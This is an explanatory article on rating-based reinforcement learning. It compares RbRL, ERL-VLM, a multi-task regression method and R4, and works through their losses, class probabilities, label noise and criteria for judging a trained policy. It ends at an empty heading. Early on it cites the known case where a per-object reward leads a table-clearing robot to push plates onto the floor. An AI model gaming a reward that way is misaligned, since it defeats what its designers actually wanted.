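# Learning a reward from teacher ratings, and checking whether the trained policy earns good ratings

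## What does it mean for a policy to satisfy a teacher's ratings?

Rating-based reinforcement learning is a method for training a robot or software agent when nobody has a formula for the behaviour they want. A teacher watches examples of behaviour and sorts them into a few ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A program fits a scoring function to those labels, and the agent then learns by trial and error to score highly. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and introduced its first algorithm, RbRL. The goal is for the trained agent to behave in ways the teacher would rate well, but most published experiments measure something else, usually the agent's score under a benchmark's own hidden reward.

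Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward that somebody has already written. Take a robot that clears a table after dinner. At each time step the robot is in some state (the positions of its arm, the plates and the glasses) and takes an action (a small command to its motors), which leads to a new state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short piece of one. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number for every state and action, and the return of a trajectory adds those numbers up:

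$$G_r(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Each run of the policy produces a new trajectory, called a rollout. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the kitchen and in the robot's choices.

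Writing $r$ is the hard part. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used table cleaning as an example of a task with no obvious reward function, and warned that a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. For instance, giving one point for each object that leaves the tabletop rewards pushing plates onto the floor.

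White and colleagues therefore use a Markov decision process without a reward, written MDP\R. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP\R consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the number of rating classes, $n$. The teacher gives each trajectory or segment $\tau$ a class $c(\tau)$ from 0, the worst, to $n-1$, the best. With three classes, the table robot might get a 0 for breaking a glass, a 1 for leaving half the dishes behind and a 2 for clearing everything intact.

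The rated set consists of the trajectories the teacher has rated, together with their classes. A program fits a function to this set, called the learned reward $\hat r$, and the sum of $\hat r$ over a trajectory is its predicted return. The teacher can be a person, a model or a program. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini model rate images of the agent's behaviour. Many experiments use a simulated teacher, a program that sorts trajectories into classes by applying fixed thresholds to the environment return (the sum of the benchmark's built-in reward, which is hidden from the learner).

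### Ratings and preferences

Teaching agents by evaluation predates rating classes. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person sends positive or negative signals about the agent's latest actions and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH, an algorithm that treats such signals as judgments of whether an action improves on the agent's current policy.

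The closer alternative to ratings is preference-based learning, where the teacher compares two segments. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair. None of these answers means that both clips are bad, so if the table robot breaks one glass in one clip and two in the other, the teacher can only report that the first clip is better. White and colleagues phrase the missing answer as "A is better than B, but they're both bad!"

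The gap is also visible in the mathematics. Christiano and colleagues model the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 as

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

where $\hat R$ is the undiscounted sum of the learned reward over a segment. Now add a constant $b$ to the reward at every step. If both segments have $k$ steps, both sums rise by $kb$, every term gains the same factor $e^{kb}$, and the factor cancels. The prediction does not move. So no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can fix the point on the reward scale where behaviour stops being bad and starts being good.

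A rating carries that information, at least when the teacher gives it. It can also carry more information than a preference, since a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, while a choice among five classes conveys up to about 2.3 bits. But two attempts that both get "good" look the same in the data, even if the teacher could easily pick the better one. White and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using ratings for fast early learning and preferences to refine the result.

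Rating classes are absolute labels, so we can use them to ask whether a policy is good, whereas preferences only let us ask whether it is better than another policy.

### Three meanings of success

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) states the field's goal more explicitly than any other work. The learner must fit a reward function to the teacher's ratings, then find a policy that maximises expected return under that reward, "such that the resulting policy produces behaviors that satisfy the teacher's ratings". The paper's method, R4, fits the order of the rating classes, but the goal applies to any method that learns a reward from ratings.

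The clause beginning "such that" could be a requirement or a hope. The formula that the policy maximises contains only the learned reward and has no term for the class a teacher would give the result, so the optimisation does not enforce that clause. If the behaviour satisfies the ratings, it is because the learned reward was good enough and the training worked. A footnote to the same sentence says that "reward evaluation is not well defined in the literature" and cites Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*.

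That paper describes reward evaluation as assessing whether a reward function captures the intended task. The usual method is to train a policy on the reward and look at its rollouts. Muslimani and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, leads people to tailor the reward to one algorithm or environment configuration, and ignores how the agent behaves while it is still learning. They prefer to score the reward directly, by how well its ordering of trajectories agrees with a person's. Their objections are reasonable for evaluating a reward, but they have less force for evaluating a finished policy, because then the rollouts are the object of interest.

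At least three different questions hide in the word "success" here, and a method can pass on one and fail on another.

By Kharyal and colleagues' definition, a learned reward fits the rated set if, whenever the teacher put one trajectory in a higher class than another, its predicted return is also higher. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) similarly equates a low training loss with close agreement between human and estimated ratings. Luu and colleagues describe the aim of the fitting as matching the distributions of predicted and collected ratings, which is a weak condition if it refers only to overall proportions. If the teacher called 20 of 100 segments "bad", RbRL sets its class boundaries so that the 20 segments with the lowest predicted returns land in "bad", whichever segments those are. The proportions then match even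 for a useless reward, so getting the individual segments right depends on the loss.

Checking whether the learned reward orders *unrated* trajectories as the teacher would requires ratings that the program did not train on. The human study by Kharyal and colleagues produced some. Participants had 159 clips to rate in Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, and 115 in Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward, and the researchers drew 100 ratings per person to fit each reward. The leftover ratings could serve as a test, but they would only cover clips from the same source as the training data. A reward might order those clips correctly and still misjudge kinds of behaviour that no clip contained.

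Only one of the three questions is about the policy, namely whether the teacher would rate its rollouts highly. A good answer to either of the other two does not settle it. The learned reward for the table robot could order every attempt correctly, including unrated ones, while the training algorithm gets stuck on a policy that leaves the arm idle. Conversely, a reward that wrongly ranks a broken glass above an idle arm fails to fit the rated set, but if it ranks a clean table highest, training on it may still produce a robot that clears the table perfectly every time.

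Published results mostly answer a fourth question, how much environment return the policy collects. Kharyal and colleagues measure performance this way, even in the experiments where people gave the ratings. Rose and colleagues do too, despite what they write about agreement between ratings. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, average the return over ten runs. White and colleagues use return for two of the three tasks in their user study. The third was a backflip, for which the benchmark has no suitable reward, so they made videos of the learned policies and reported that the backflip from ratings "fits better with our understanding of a desired backflip". The researchers made this judgment, not the six participants who had done the teaching. Christiano and colleagues came closer to asking the teachers in the older preference paper. Where no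 reward function existed, they planned to have a human judge how well the behaviour fulfilled a goal written in plain language.

Average environment return is not a safe substitute for ratings, even when the teacher is simulated. The simulated teacher's class for each rollout depends on that rollout's return, but papers report averages. Rose and colleagues give an example in which the maximum return is 50 and a cut at 25 makes two classes. If ten rollouts each return 24, their average is 24 and all ten are "bad". If five return 0 and five return 48, the average is the same, but half of them are "good".

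### Four candidate criteria

Suppose someone does ask the right question and has the teacher rate $m$ rollouts of the finished policy. The outcome is a list of $m$ classes, and the word "satisfy" does not determine which lists pass. There are at least four sensible ways to decide:

- the mean class, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j c(\tau_j)$, where higher is better;
- the share of rollouts in the top class, $n-1$;
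- the share of rollouts in the lowest class, 0, where lower is better;
- a floor, which the policy passes only if every rollout reaches some minimum class chosen in advance.

They can disagree about which policy is best. Imagine three table-clearing robots, with twenty rollouts each and three classes:

| Robot | "bad" | "neutral" | "good" | Mean class | Top share | Lowest share | All at least "neutral" |
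| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 7 | 12 | 1.55 | 60% | 5% | no |
| B | 6 | 0 | 14 | 1.40 | 70% | 30% | no |
| C | 0 | 12 | 8 | 1.40 | 40% | 0% | yes |

Robot A has the highest mean rating, and B is rated "good" most often. C never breaks a glass, so it has the lowest share of bad ratings and is the only one to meet the minimum. Which of them satisfies the teacher depends on how much a broken glass matters to the teacher, which the ratings don't show.

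The mean treats the step from "bad" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "good", although the teacher only gave the order of the classes. The top share doesn't reflect how bad the failures are. A robot that stands still may score well on the lowest share, which doesn't reflect whether anything went well. A floor is the strictest of the four criteria and the hardest to establish, because one bad rollout refutes it and no finite number of acceptable rollouts proves it.

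The papers on rating-based learning do not choose among the four. They default to expected return, which comes with the objective and behaves most like the mean. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car gets a return of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If a teacher rates a crash 0, a parked car 1 and a safe drive 2, the policy that sometimes crashes also does better on the mean class (1.8 against 1) and the top share. Staying parked does better on the lowest share and a floor at class 1, and both policies fail a floor at class 2.

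*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an explicit standard. It counts every segment below the top class as failed, so on a four-class scale where the top class is "very good", even a "good" segment fails. The training objective pushes the policy away from all the failed classes, and most strongly from the lowest. This looks like the top-share criterion with some extra concern for the worst cases, but the paper presents it as a rule for training, not as a pass mark for the finished policy.

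All four criteria also assume that a class means the same thing each time the teacher uses it. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants chose how many classes to use, from 4 to 12 in practice, and could add a new lowest class if they saw something worse than anything before. The top class is much narrower on a twelve-class scale than on a four-class one, and a clip placed in the lowest class early in a session may no longer be there by the end.

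A teacher's standards can also shift with what they have just seen. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog whose moves the researchers had scripted. Everyone saw the same mediocre route in the last episode and scored each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that route earned 9.8 on average after two episodes of bad behaviour, −18.3 after two of the same mediocre behaviour, and −10.8 after two of good behaviour. The workers scored single steps rather than classifying whole trajectories, so the effect on ratings may be smaller. If it carries over, a teacher who has rated an untrained robot's rollout could give the same rollout a lower class after watching the trained robot do better.

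## How are rating classes turned into a reward?

Even if the teacher's standards hold steady, the teacher has only assigned a class to each segment, and RbRL needs a reward for each step. It starts with a neural network that gives arbitrary rewards. It then repeatedly computes how probable the teacher's ratings would be if the network's rewards were right, and adjusts the network to make the ratings more probable.

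### From rewards to class probabilities

White and colleagues begin with the predicted return of each segment, $\hat R(\sigma)$, which is the usual discounted sum of predicted rewards. A rating constrains only this sum, so we can't tell from a single rating which of the 50 steps in a segment earned it. Luu and colleagues avoid this problem in MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, by having their vision-language model rate one image at a time, so each segment is a single step.

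The program then rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the rated set $X$ becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$x=\tilde R(\sigma)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma)-\min_{X}\hat R}{\max_{X}\hat R-\min_{X}\hat R}$$

Suppose the teacher rated ten attempts by the table-clearing robot, calling four "bad", three "neutral" and three "good". If the lowest predicted return is −2 and the highest is 6, an attempt with a predicted return of 2 gets $x=0.5$.

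The program then sets the class boundaries $B_0=0\le B_1\le\dots\le B_n=1$. It sorts the attempts by $x$ and cuts the list so that each class gets as many attempts as the teacher put in it. Suppose the sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0.5, 0.65, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and the teacher rated four attempts "bad". The first cut is then halfway between the fourth and fifth values, at 0.4. The other is halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7.

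Each attempt then gets a probability for every class:

$$Q_i(x)=\frac{e^{-k(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(x-B_j)(x-B_{j+1})}}$$

The product $(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1})$ is negative only when $x$ lies between the two boundaries of class $i$, so class $i$ then has the largest exponent and is the most probable. The constant $k$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor that class, and White and colleagues describe it as a setting for the noise in the teacher's labels.

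With $k=30$, the attempt at $x=0.5$ has exponents of −1.5 for "bad", 0.6 for "neutral" and −3 for "good". Raising $e$ to those powers gives 0.22, 1.82 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.11, 0.87 and 0.02.

The last step compares these probabilities with the teacher's ratings, using the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\sum_{\sigma\in X}\ln Q_{c(\sigma)}\big(\tilde R(\sigma)\big)$$

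Only the probability of the class the teacher chose enters the sum. The attempt at 0.5 adds 0.14 to the loss if the teacher called it "neutral", 2.24 if "bad" and 3.74 if "good". Gradient descent changes the network's weights to reduce the total. The new weights produce new rewards, which change the returns and the boundaries, so the calculation starts again.

The formula for $Q$ uses $x$ and the boundaries, which both depend on every other segment in the rated set. White and colleagues stress that they model a segment's rating without comparing it to other segments. This is true of the teacher's task, and of the formula once $x$ and the boundaries are known.

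The rescaling also discards the reward's zero point and scale. As with preferences, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the loss when the segments are equally long. Unlike with preferences, multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change it either. The teacher's absolute standard is therefore stored in the boundaries, while the policy trains on $\hat r$ alone, which has no natural zero. This matters when an attempt can end early, because a constant added to every step favours long attempts if it is positive and short ones if it is negative. Two rewards with the same loss can therefore train quite different behaviour.

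### Where each class is most likely

According to White and colleagues, $Q_i$ is highest when the return falls halfway between the boundaries of class $i$, and drops steadily on both sides. They illustrate this with five equal classes and $k=30$. It is true of the numerator on its own, but the denominator depends on $x$ too. Multiplying out the exponent gives

$$-k(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1})=-kx^2+k(B_i+B_{i+1})\,x-kB_iB_{i+1}$$

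The term $-kx^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the fraction. What remains is a straight line in $x$ for each class, and the lines get steeper from the bottom class to the top. So the probability of the top class keeps rising with $x$, and the probability of the bottom class keeps falling. Neither has a peak at its midpoint. Putting White and colleagues' own settings into the formula gives these values:

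| Rescaled return | Lowest class | Middle class | Top class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 (midpoint of lowest) | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 (midpoint of middle) | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 (midpoint of top) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Between 0.9 and 1.0 the numerator for the top class falls by 26%, but the denominator falls by 38%, so the probability goes up.

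The slope shows what happens to the classes in between. Write $m_i$ for the midpoint of class $i$, and $\bar m(x)$ for the average of all the midpoints, weighted by their probabilities at $x$. Then

$$\frac{d\ln Q_i}{dx}=2k\,\big(m_i-\bar m(x)\big)$$

A class peaks where the average midpoint equals its own midpoint. The average can never reach the highest or lowest midpoint, so the highest and lowest classes have no peak. With five equal classes, the middle one peaks at exactly 0.5, and the second-lowest peaks at 0.298, close to its midpoint of 0.3. In the table robot's example, "neutral" has a midpoint of 0.55 and peaks at 0.542. Kharyal and colleagues repeat the claim that each class peaks at its midpoint in their critique of RbRL, although the derivative in their appendix contains the same cancellation.

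When the classes have equal widths, $Q$ is a version of the generalised partial credit model, which statisticians use for exam questions with answers such as "incorrect", "partially correct" and "completely correct". The US National Center for Education Statistics describes the resulting pattern, in which weak students are most likely to be wrong, stronger students to be partly right, and the strongest to be completely right. Even among the strongest students, greater ability isn't expected to lower marks.

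As the formula stands, a higher predicted return always makes the top class more probable, which helps when training the policy. If "good" peaked at its midpoint, an agent that maximised predicted return would go past the peak, and its behaviour would become less likely to be "good" under the reward model. The loss also moves top-class segments towards 1 and bottom-class segments towards 0, rather than gathering them at their midpoints. It still flattens differences within a class, which is what Kharyal and colleagues object to.

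But the top class's probability keeps rising past a rescaled return of 1. A new rollout can have a higher predicted return than any in the rated set, and at a rescaled return of 1.2 the five-class formula gives the top class a probability of 0.99, which no rating supports.

All of this assumes a fairly large $k$. In a short tuning study with a simulated teacher, Rose and colleagues call $k$ a "confidence index" and recommend values near 1. They also try a version of $Q$ based on the distance to each class's midpoint. With $k=1$ and five equal classes, the original formula gives the top class a probability of only 0.26 at $x=1$, when an even split would give it 0.20. The second-lowest class has no peak, and its probability falls from 0.244 at $x=0$ to 0.224 at its midpoint. The loss therefore moves "bad" segments towards 0 along with the "very bad" ones, but less strongly. A reward can still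 learn to separate good behaviour from poor behaviour, but $Q$ is hardly usable for predicting the teacher's ratings.

### When most ratings are "bad"

An untrained robot breaks many glasses, so most early ratings are "bad". A fitting procedure that weights all ratings equally will mainly fit those. White and colleagues list this imbalance as a limitation of RbRL. They add that long training on the policy's own behaviour may not help, because the collected ratings can become very unbalanced.

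The balance of ratings changes faster in some tasks than in others. In MetaWorld, Luu and colleagues saw the share of "good" ratings grow as the agent learned. In ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores, "average" ratings became more common but "good" ones barely did, because success comes only at the end of an attempt.

Luu and colleagues attribute the damage to how the program handles batches, the small samples on which it computes each update. Their version of RbRL rescales returns and sets class boundaries within each batch instead of across the whole rated set. Suppose every segment in a batch is rated "bad". The boundary rule then gives "bad" the whole range from 0 to 1 and leaves the other two classes only the point 1. Rescaling still stretches the batch's returns from 0 to 1, so one bad segment must sit at 1, where all three classes have a probability of one third. The loss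 penalises the network for that segment, whichever one it is, and no change to the rewards can remove the penalty. The batch also contains no evidence about how "bad" differs from "good".

In their experiments the learned reward tended to predict the most common class for everything. ERL-VLM, their improved method, has two remedies for the imbalance:

- stratified sampling, which builds every batch so that it includes segments from all the classes;
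- class weights, which scale each segment's loss according to how common its class is.

At the reported batch size of 512, batches with only one class should be rare. If one rating in a hundred is better than "bad", a random batch contains none of the better ones about 0.6% of the time. If it is one in a thousand, that rises to 60%. So the boundaries collapse only if the rated set is very lopsided, and milder imbalance probably does harm through the number of "bad" terms in the loss. Stratified sampling helps with both problems if the teacher has used every class at least once, but it can't add information. If the rated set has five "good" segments, the network trains on the same five repeatedly.

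### When ratings are wrong

ERL-VLM also changes the loss itself, because a vision-language model makes mistakes. Luu and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes gave different ratings to identical segments, even with its randomness setting at zero. Cross-entropy reacts strongly to such errors, since $-\ln Q$ grows without limit as the probability of the chosen class approaches zero. They replace it with the mean absolute error (MAE), which for one segment is

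$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big|\mu(i)-Q_i\big|=2\,(1-Q_c)$$

Here $\mu(i)$ is 1 for the class $c$ that the teacher chose and 0 for the others. This loss can never exceed 2.

The table robot's attempt at $x=0.5$ shows the difference. In the table below, "push" is the rate at which the loss falls as $x$ rises, with the boundaries held fixed. A negative push lowers the attempt's predicted return.

| Teacher's rating | Probability | Cross-entropy | Its push | MAE | Its push |
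| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "bad" | 0.11 | 2.24 | −19.2 | 1.79 | −4.1 |
| "neutral" | 0.87 | 0.14 | +1.8 | 0.26 | +3.1 |
| "good" | 0.02 | 3.74 | +19.8 | 1.95 | +0.9 |

Under cross-entropy, a mistaken "good" rating produces a gradient about eleven times as large as a correct "neutral" rating does. Under MAE, the mistaken rating's gradient is less than a third as large as the correct one's, because MAE multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $2Q_c$, which is small when the model assigns the rating a low probability.

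Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common remedy in preference-based learning, and found it ineffective. They kept cross-entropy but spread 10% of each label's weight evenly over the three classes, so that "good" became 93% "good" and about 3% each of the others. They suspect smoothing failed because the share of wrong ratings is unknown. A simpler reason may be that it offers little protection against them. In the example above, smoothing reduces the push of a mistaken "good" only from 19.8 to 17.9.

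The theoretical case for MAE comes from *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017). It rests on a property called symmetry: add up the loss over all the labels a segment could have received, and the total is the same whatever the network predicts. For MAE the total is always $2(n-1)$. Now suppose that a share $\eta$ of the ratings is wrong, and that the errors fall evenly on the other classes. If $c$ is the correct class and $\ell_c$ the loss for it, the expected loss is

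$$(1-\eta)\,\ell_c+\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne c}\ell_j=\Big(1-\frac{\eta n}{n-1}\Big)\ell_c+\text{constant}$$

As long as the bracket is positive, the rewards that minimise the noisy loss also minimise the clean loss. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) gives the limit as $\eta<(n-1)/n$, so with three classes this would still hold if almost two thirds of the ratings were wrong.

This result does not hold for rating-based learning. It requires errors to be spread evenly, but Gemini's errors are biased in one direction. With a scale of two or four classes, Gemini sometimes gave low ratings to images in which the drawer it was judging was already open. The result also applies to the expected loss, not to the loss on a few hundred ratings. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), which states the symmetry condition in its current form,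 cites experiments in which deep networks memorised random labels.

Correcting for class imbalance also weakens the protection against wrong ratings. Imagine 1,000 segments, of which 800 are bad, 150 neutral and 50 good, with 20% of the ratings wrong and the errors evenly spread. Of the bad segments, 640 are labelled "bad" and 80 "good", a ratio of 8 to 1. But only 135 segments in total are labelled "good", against 660 labelled "bad". If every batch gives the classes equal weight, each "good" label counts for much more, and the ratio shrinks to about 1.6 to 1. The correct label still outweighs the wrong one, but about 59% of the segments labelled "good" in each balanced batch are actually bad.

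MAE also has a drawback, because it treats a small $Q_c$ the same way whether the teacher made a mistake or the network misjudged the segment. Early in training, the network misjudges nearly every segment. Ghosh and colleagues warn that training with MAE is slow because its gradient quickly fades, and *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* describes mixing such losses with cross-entropy when the network learns too little from the data.

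Luu and colleagues print the formula for the class probabilities without $k$, which is equivalent to setting $k=1$. The three probabilities at $x=0.5$ are then 0.33, 0.35 and 0.31, so multiplying by $2Q_c$ scales the gradient by nearly the same factor for every rating, and MAE weights the ratings much as cross-entropy does. Yet MAE helped more than any other change in their experiments, which is puzzling. Perhaps their code uses a larger $k$, since they built it on White and colleagues' implementation. If not, the usual explanation, that MAE discounts implausible ratings, accounts for little of the improvement.

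### Adding a numerical target

Wu and colleagues instead object that cross-entropy treats the classes as unordered. They argue that a rating of 3 should count as closer to 4 than to 1, and that cross-entropy "fails to reflect such proximity in the loss".

RbRL's loss accounts for the order of the classes, because all the probabilities come from one number and a set of ordered boundaries. The criticism is fair for an ordinary classifier, which has a separate output for each class. With five equal classes and $k=30$ in RbRL, suppose the teacher rated a segment 3. The loss is 1.47 if the network puts the segment in the middle of class 4, and 5.28 if the network puts it in the middle of class 1.

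Their multi-task method does add something else. Alongside the cross-entropy, it fits the predicted return to a numerical target computed from the rating class $y$:

$$R_{\text{target}}(\sigma)=\ln\Big(1+\alpha\sum_t y\Big),\qquad L_{\text{reg}}=\big(\hat R(\sigma)-R_{\text{target}}(\sigma)\big)^2$$

The sum adds $y$ once for every step of the segment, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the experiments. The formula uses the raw return, before rescaling, so the regression fixes the zero point and scale of the reward, which the cross-entropy does not determine. That seems a better argument for the method than the one about order.

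The logarithm builds in a strong assumption about how far apart the classes are. With 50 steps in the sum, the targets for classes 0 to 4 are 0, 3.26, 3.93, 4.33 and 4.62. The gap between the bottom two classes is more than eleven times the gap between the top two, and nothing in the teacher's ratings justifies that ratio. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to compress large values and keep training stable while most of the ratings are low. A reward that fits these targets well would reward the table robot far more for getting out of the lowest class than for improving from good to excellent.

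Squared error also produces a large loss when the teacher makes a mistake at the bottom of the scale. If the teacher gives a 1 to a segment that deserved a 0, a network that predicted the return exactly incurs a loss of about 10.6. If the teacher confuses classes 3 and 4 instead, the loss is 0.08.

To combine the two losses, Wu and colleagues borrow a technique from computer vision. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) proposed weighting each task by an estimate of its uncertainty, which the network learns along with everything else. The combined loss is

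$$L=\frac{L_{CE}}{2\lambda_{cls}^2}+\ln\lambda_{cls}+\frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_{reg}^2}+\ln\lambda_{reg}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy and the two $\lambda$s are learned. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the weight of its loss, and the logarithms stop the program from making both weights vanish. For a given value of either loss, the best choice is $\lambda^2$ equal to that loss, which gives it a weight of one over twice its size. A cross-entropy of 0.5 would get a weight of 1, and a regression loss of 2 would get 0.25.

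The formula gives more weight to whichever loss is currently smaller. Wu and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's confidence in each way of reading a rating, and compare this to people shifting between categories and a continuous scale. But a loss can be small because it is easy to reduce, so a larger weight doesn't show that the loss captures the teacher's judgment better. Kendall and colleagues define this kind of uncertainty as constant across all inputs, so each $\lambda$ is the same for every segment, and the method can't mark one rating as more doubtful than another. Both losses also use the same label, so an error in the teacher's rating affects both.

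## What is guaranteed when only the order of the classes is learned?

R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, requires only that trajectories in higher classes get higher predicted returns. It doesn't use Wu and colleagues' numerical targets or RbRL's class boundaries. R4 comes with a theorem about exactly which rewards meet its requirement.

### Ranking one trajectory from each class

To compute the loss, the program draws one trajectory at random from each rating class. It ranks them by predicted return, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest. Since the draw has one trajectory per class, a reward with the right order gives every trajectory a rank equal to its class. The loss is the mean squared gap between the two:

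$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat R(\tau_i)$ is the rank of a trajectory, not its return. Suppose we draw a "neutral", a "good" and a "bad" attempt for the table robot, so the classes are [1, 2, 0]. If the learned reward ranks them [0, 2, 1], the "bad" attempt is above the "neutral" one, and the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Swapping "bad" with "good" instead would give a loss of 8/3, so larger mistakes are penalized more.

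Because a single draw gives an erratic signal, the program averages 64 draws per update. Every draw includes every class, as in stratified sampling, so a lone "good" attempt carries as much weight as all the "bad" ones together. Some participants in Kharyal and colleagues' user study put only one clip in a class.

Gradient descent can't use exact ranks, because a small change in the returns usually leaves them unchanged. R4 therefore uses an existing soft ranking operator with a smoothing strength $s$. The operator divides the $n$ returns by $s$, treats the result as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and finds the nearest point in the permutahedron, a solid whose corners are all the orderings of 0 to $n-1$. If neighbouring returns are at least $s$ apart, the nearest point is a corner and the soft ranks are exact, but if they are closer, the ranks blend.

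For instance, with $s=1$, as in the experiments, returns of −1, 0.4 and 0.9 get soft ranks of 0, 1.25 and 1.75. If the attempts with these returns are rated "bad", "neutral" and "good", their order is already right, but the loss is still 0.04. Its gradient pushes the returns of the "neutral" and "good" attempts apart until they differ by 1.

The soft-rank operator can give no gradient even when the learned reward puts the attempts in the wrong order. Suppose the "neutral" attempt has a return of 0, the "bad" one 3 and the "good" one 5. The soft ranks then match the exact ranks of these returns, which wrongly place the bad attempt above the neutral one, and small changes to the rewards don't alter them. The draw therefore has a loss of 2/3 but no gradient. A reward that misorders attempts by such wide margins can only be corrected through other draws, or through the penalty on large rewards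 that Kharyal and colleagues add to the loss, which brings the returns closer together.

### What zero loss means

The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The teacher has a fixed reward function $r^*$ and sorts trajectories into classes by their return under it, without mistakes.
- The network can represent that reward function.
- The ranking operator gives exact ranks.

Under these assumptions, a reward has zero loss exactly when it fits the rated set, meaning that it correctly orders every pair of rated trajectories from different classes.

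Half of the proof starts from a reward that fits. In any draw, its predicted returns rise with the classes, so the trajectory from class 0 gets rank 0, the one from class 1 gets rank 1, and so on. Every term of the loss is therefore zero.

The other half starts from a reward that minimises the loss. The teacher's reward has zero loss and the network can represent it, so the minimum is zero. A sum of squares is zero only if each term is zero, so the ranks must equal the classes in every possible draw. Any two rated trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, where the one from the higher class has the higher rank and therefore the higher return. No draw contains two trajectories from the same class, so the loss does not constrain their order.

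The theorem requires the loss to be exactly zero, and a reward with nearly zero loss can still misorder trajectories. With 100 ratings spread evenly over four classes, two given trajectories from different classes are drawn together in only one draw out of 625. If the reward misorders only one pair, from neighbouring classes, the average loss is 0.0008.

Kharyal and colleagues call the set of zero-loss rewards "complete" because it includes every reward that fits the ratings, and therefore the teacher's, and "minimal" because it includes nothing else. Without further assumptions, any loss that shrank this set would risk excluding the teacher's actual reward.

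This is correct, but it holds for any loss that reaches zero exactly when the order is right, not only for squared rank gaps. Counting the misordered pairs would also work, if there were a way to minimise the count. So the theorem is a reason to prefer R4 to a loss that requires more than the right order, but not to other losses that require only the right order.

In fact there is a parallel theorem for preferences, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026). That paper introduces Soft-TAC, a loss that for each pair of trajectories equals

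$$1-y\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau^{(1)})-G(\tau^{(2)}))\big)$$

where $G$ is the predicted return and $y$ is 1 if the teacher preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. With noise-free preferences, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the rewards that minimise this loss are exactly those that order every pair as the teacher did. Muslimani and colleagues also use the words "complete" and "minimal", and they train on preferences derived from the ratings in Kharyal and colleagues' user study. If the derived pairs include every two clips from different classes, the two theorems pick out the same set of rewards. One difference is that $\tanh$ never quite reaches 1. At any finite $\alpha$, Soft-TAC keeps a small loss even on a correctly ordered pair, whereas R4's loss on a draw reaches zero once the gaps between returns are large enough.

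R4's assumption about the teacher is the most demanding of its three. If a teacher gives identical segments different ratings, as Luu and colleagues saw Gemini do, no reward fits the rated set, because identical segments always have the same return. The assumption also requires the teacher to judge a trajectory by a sum over its steps. If the teacher judges each trajectory by its worst moment instead, a sum of rewards may not be able to reproduce the ratings.

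### When the ranks are only approximate

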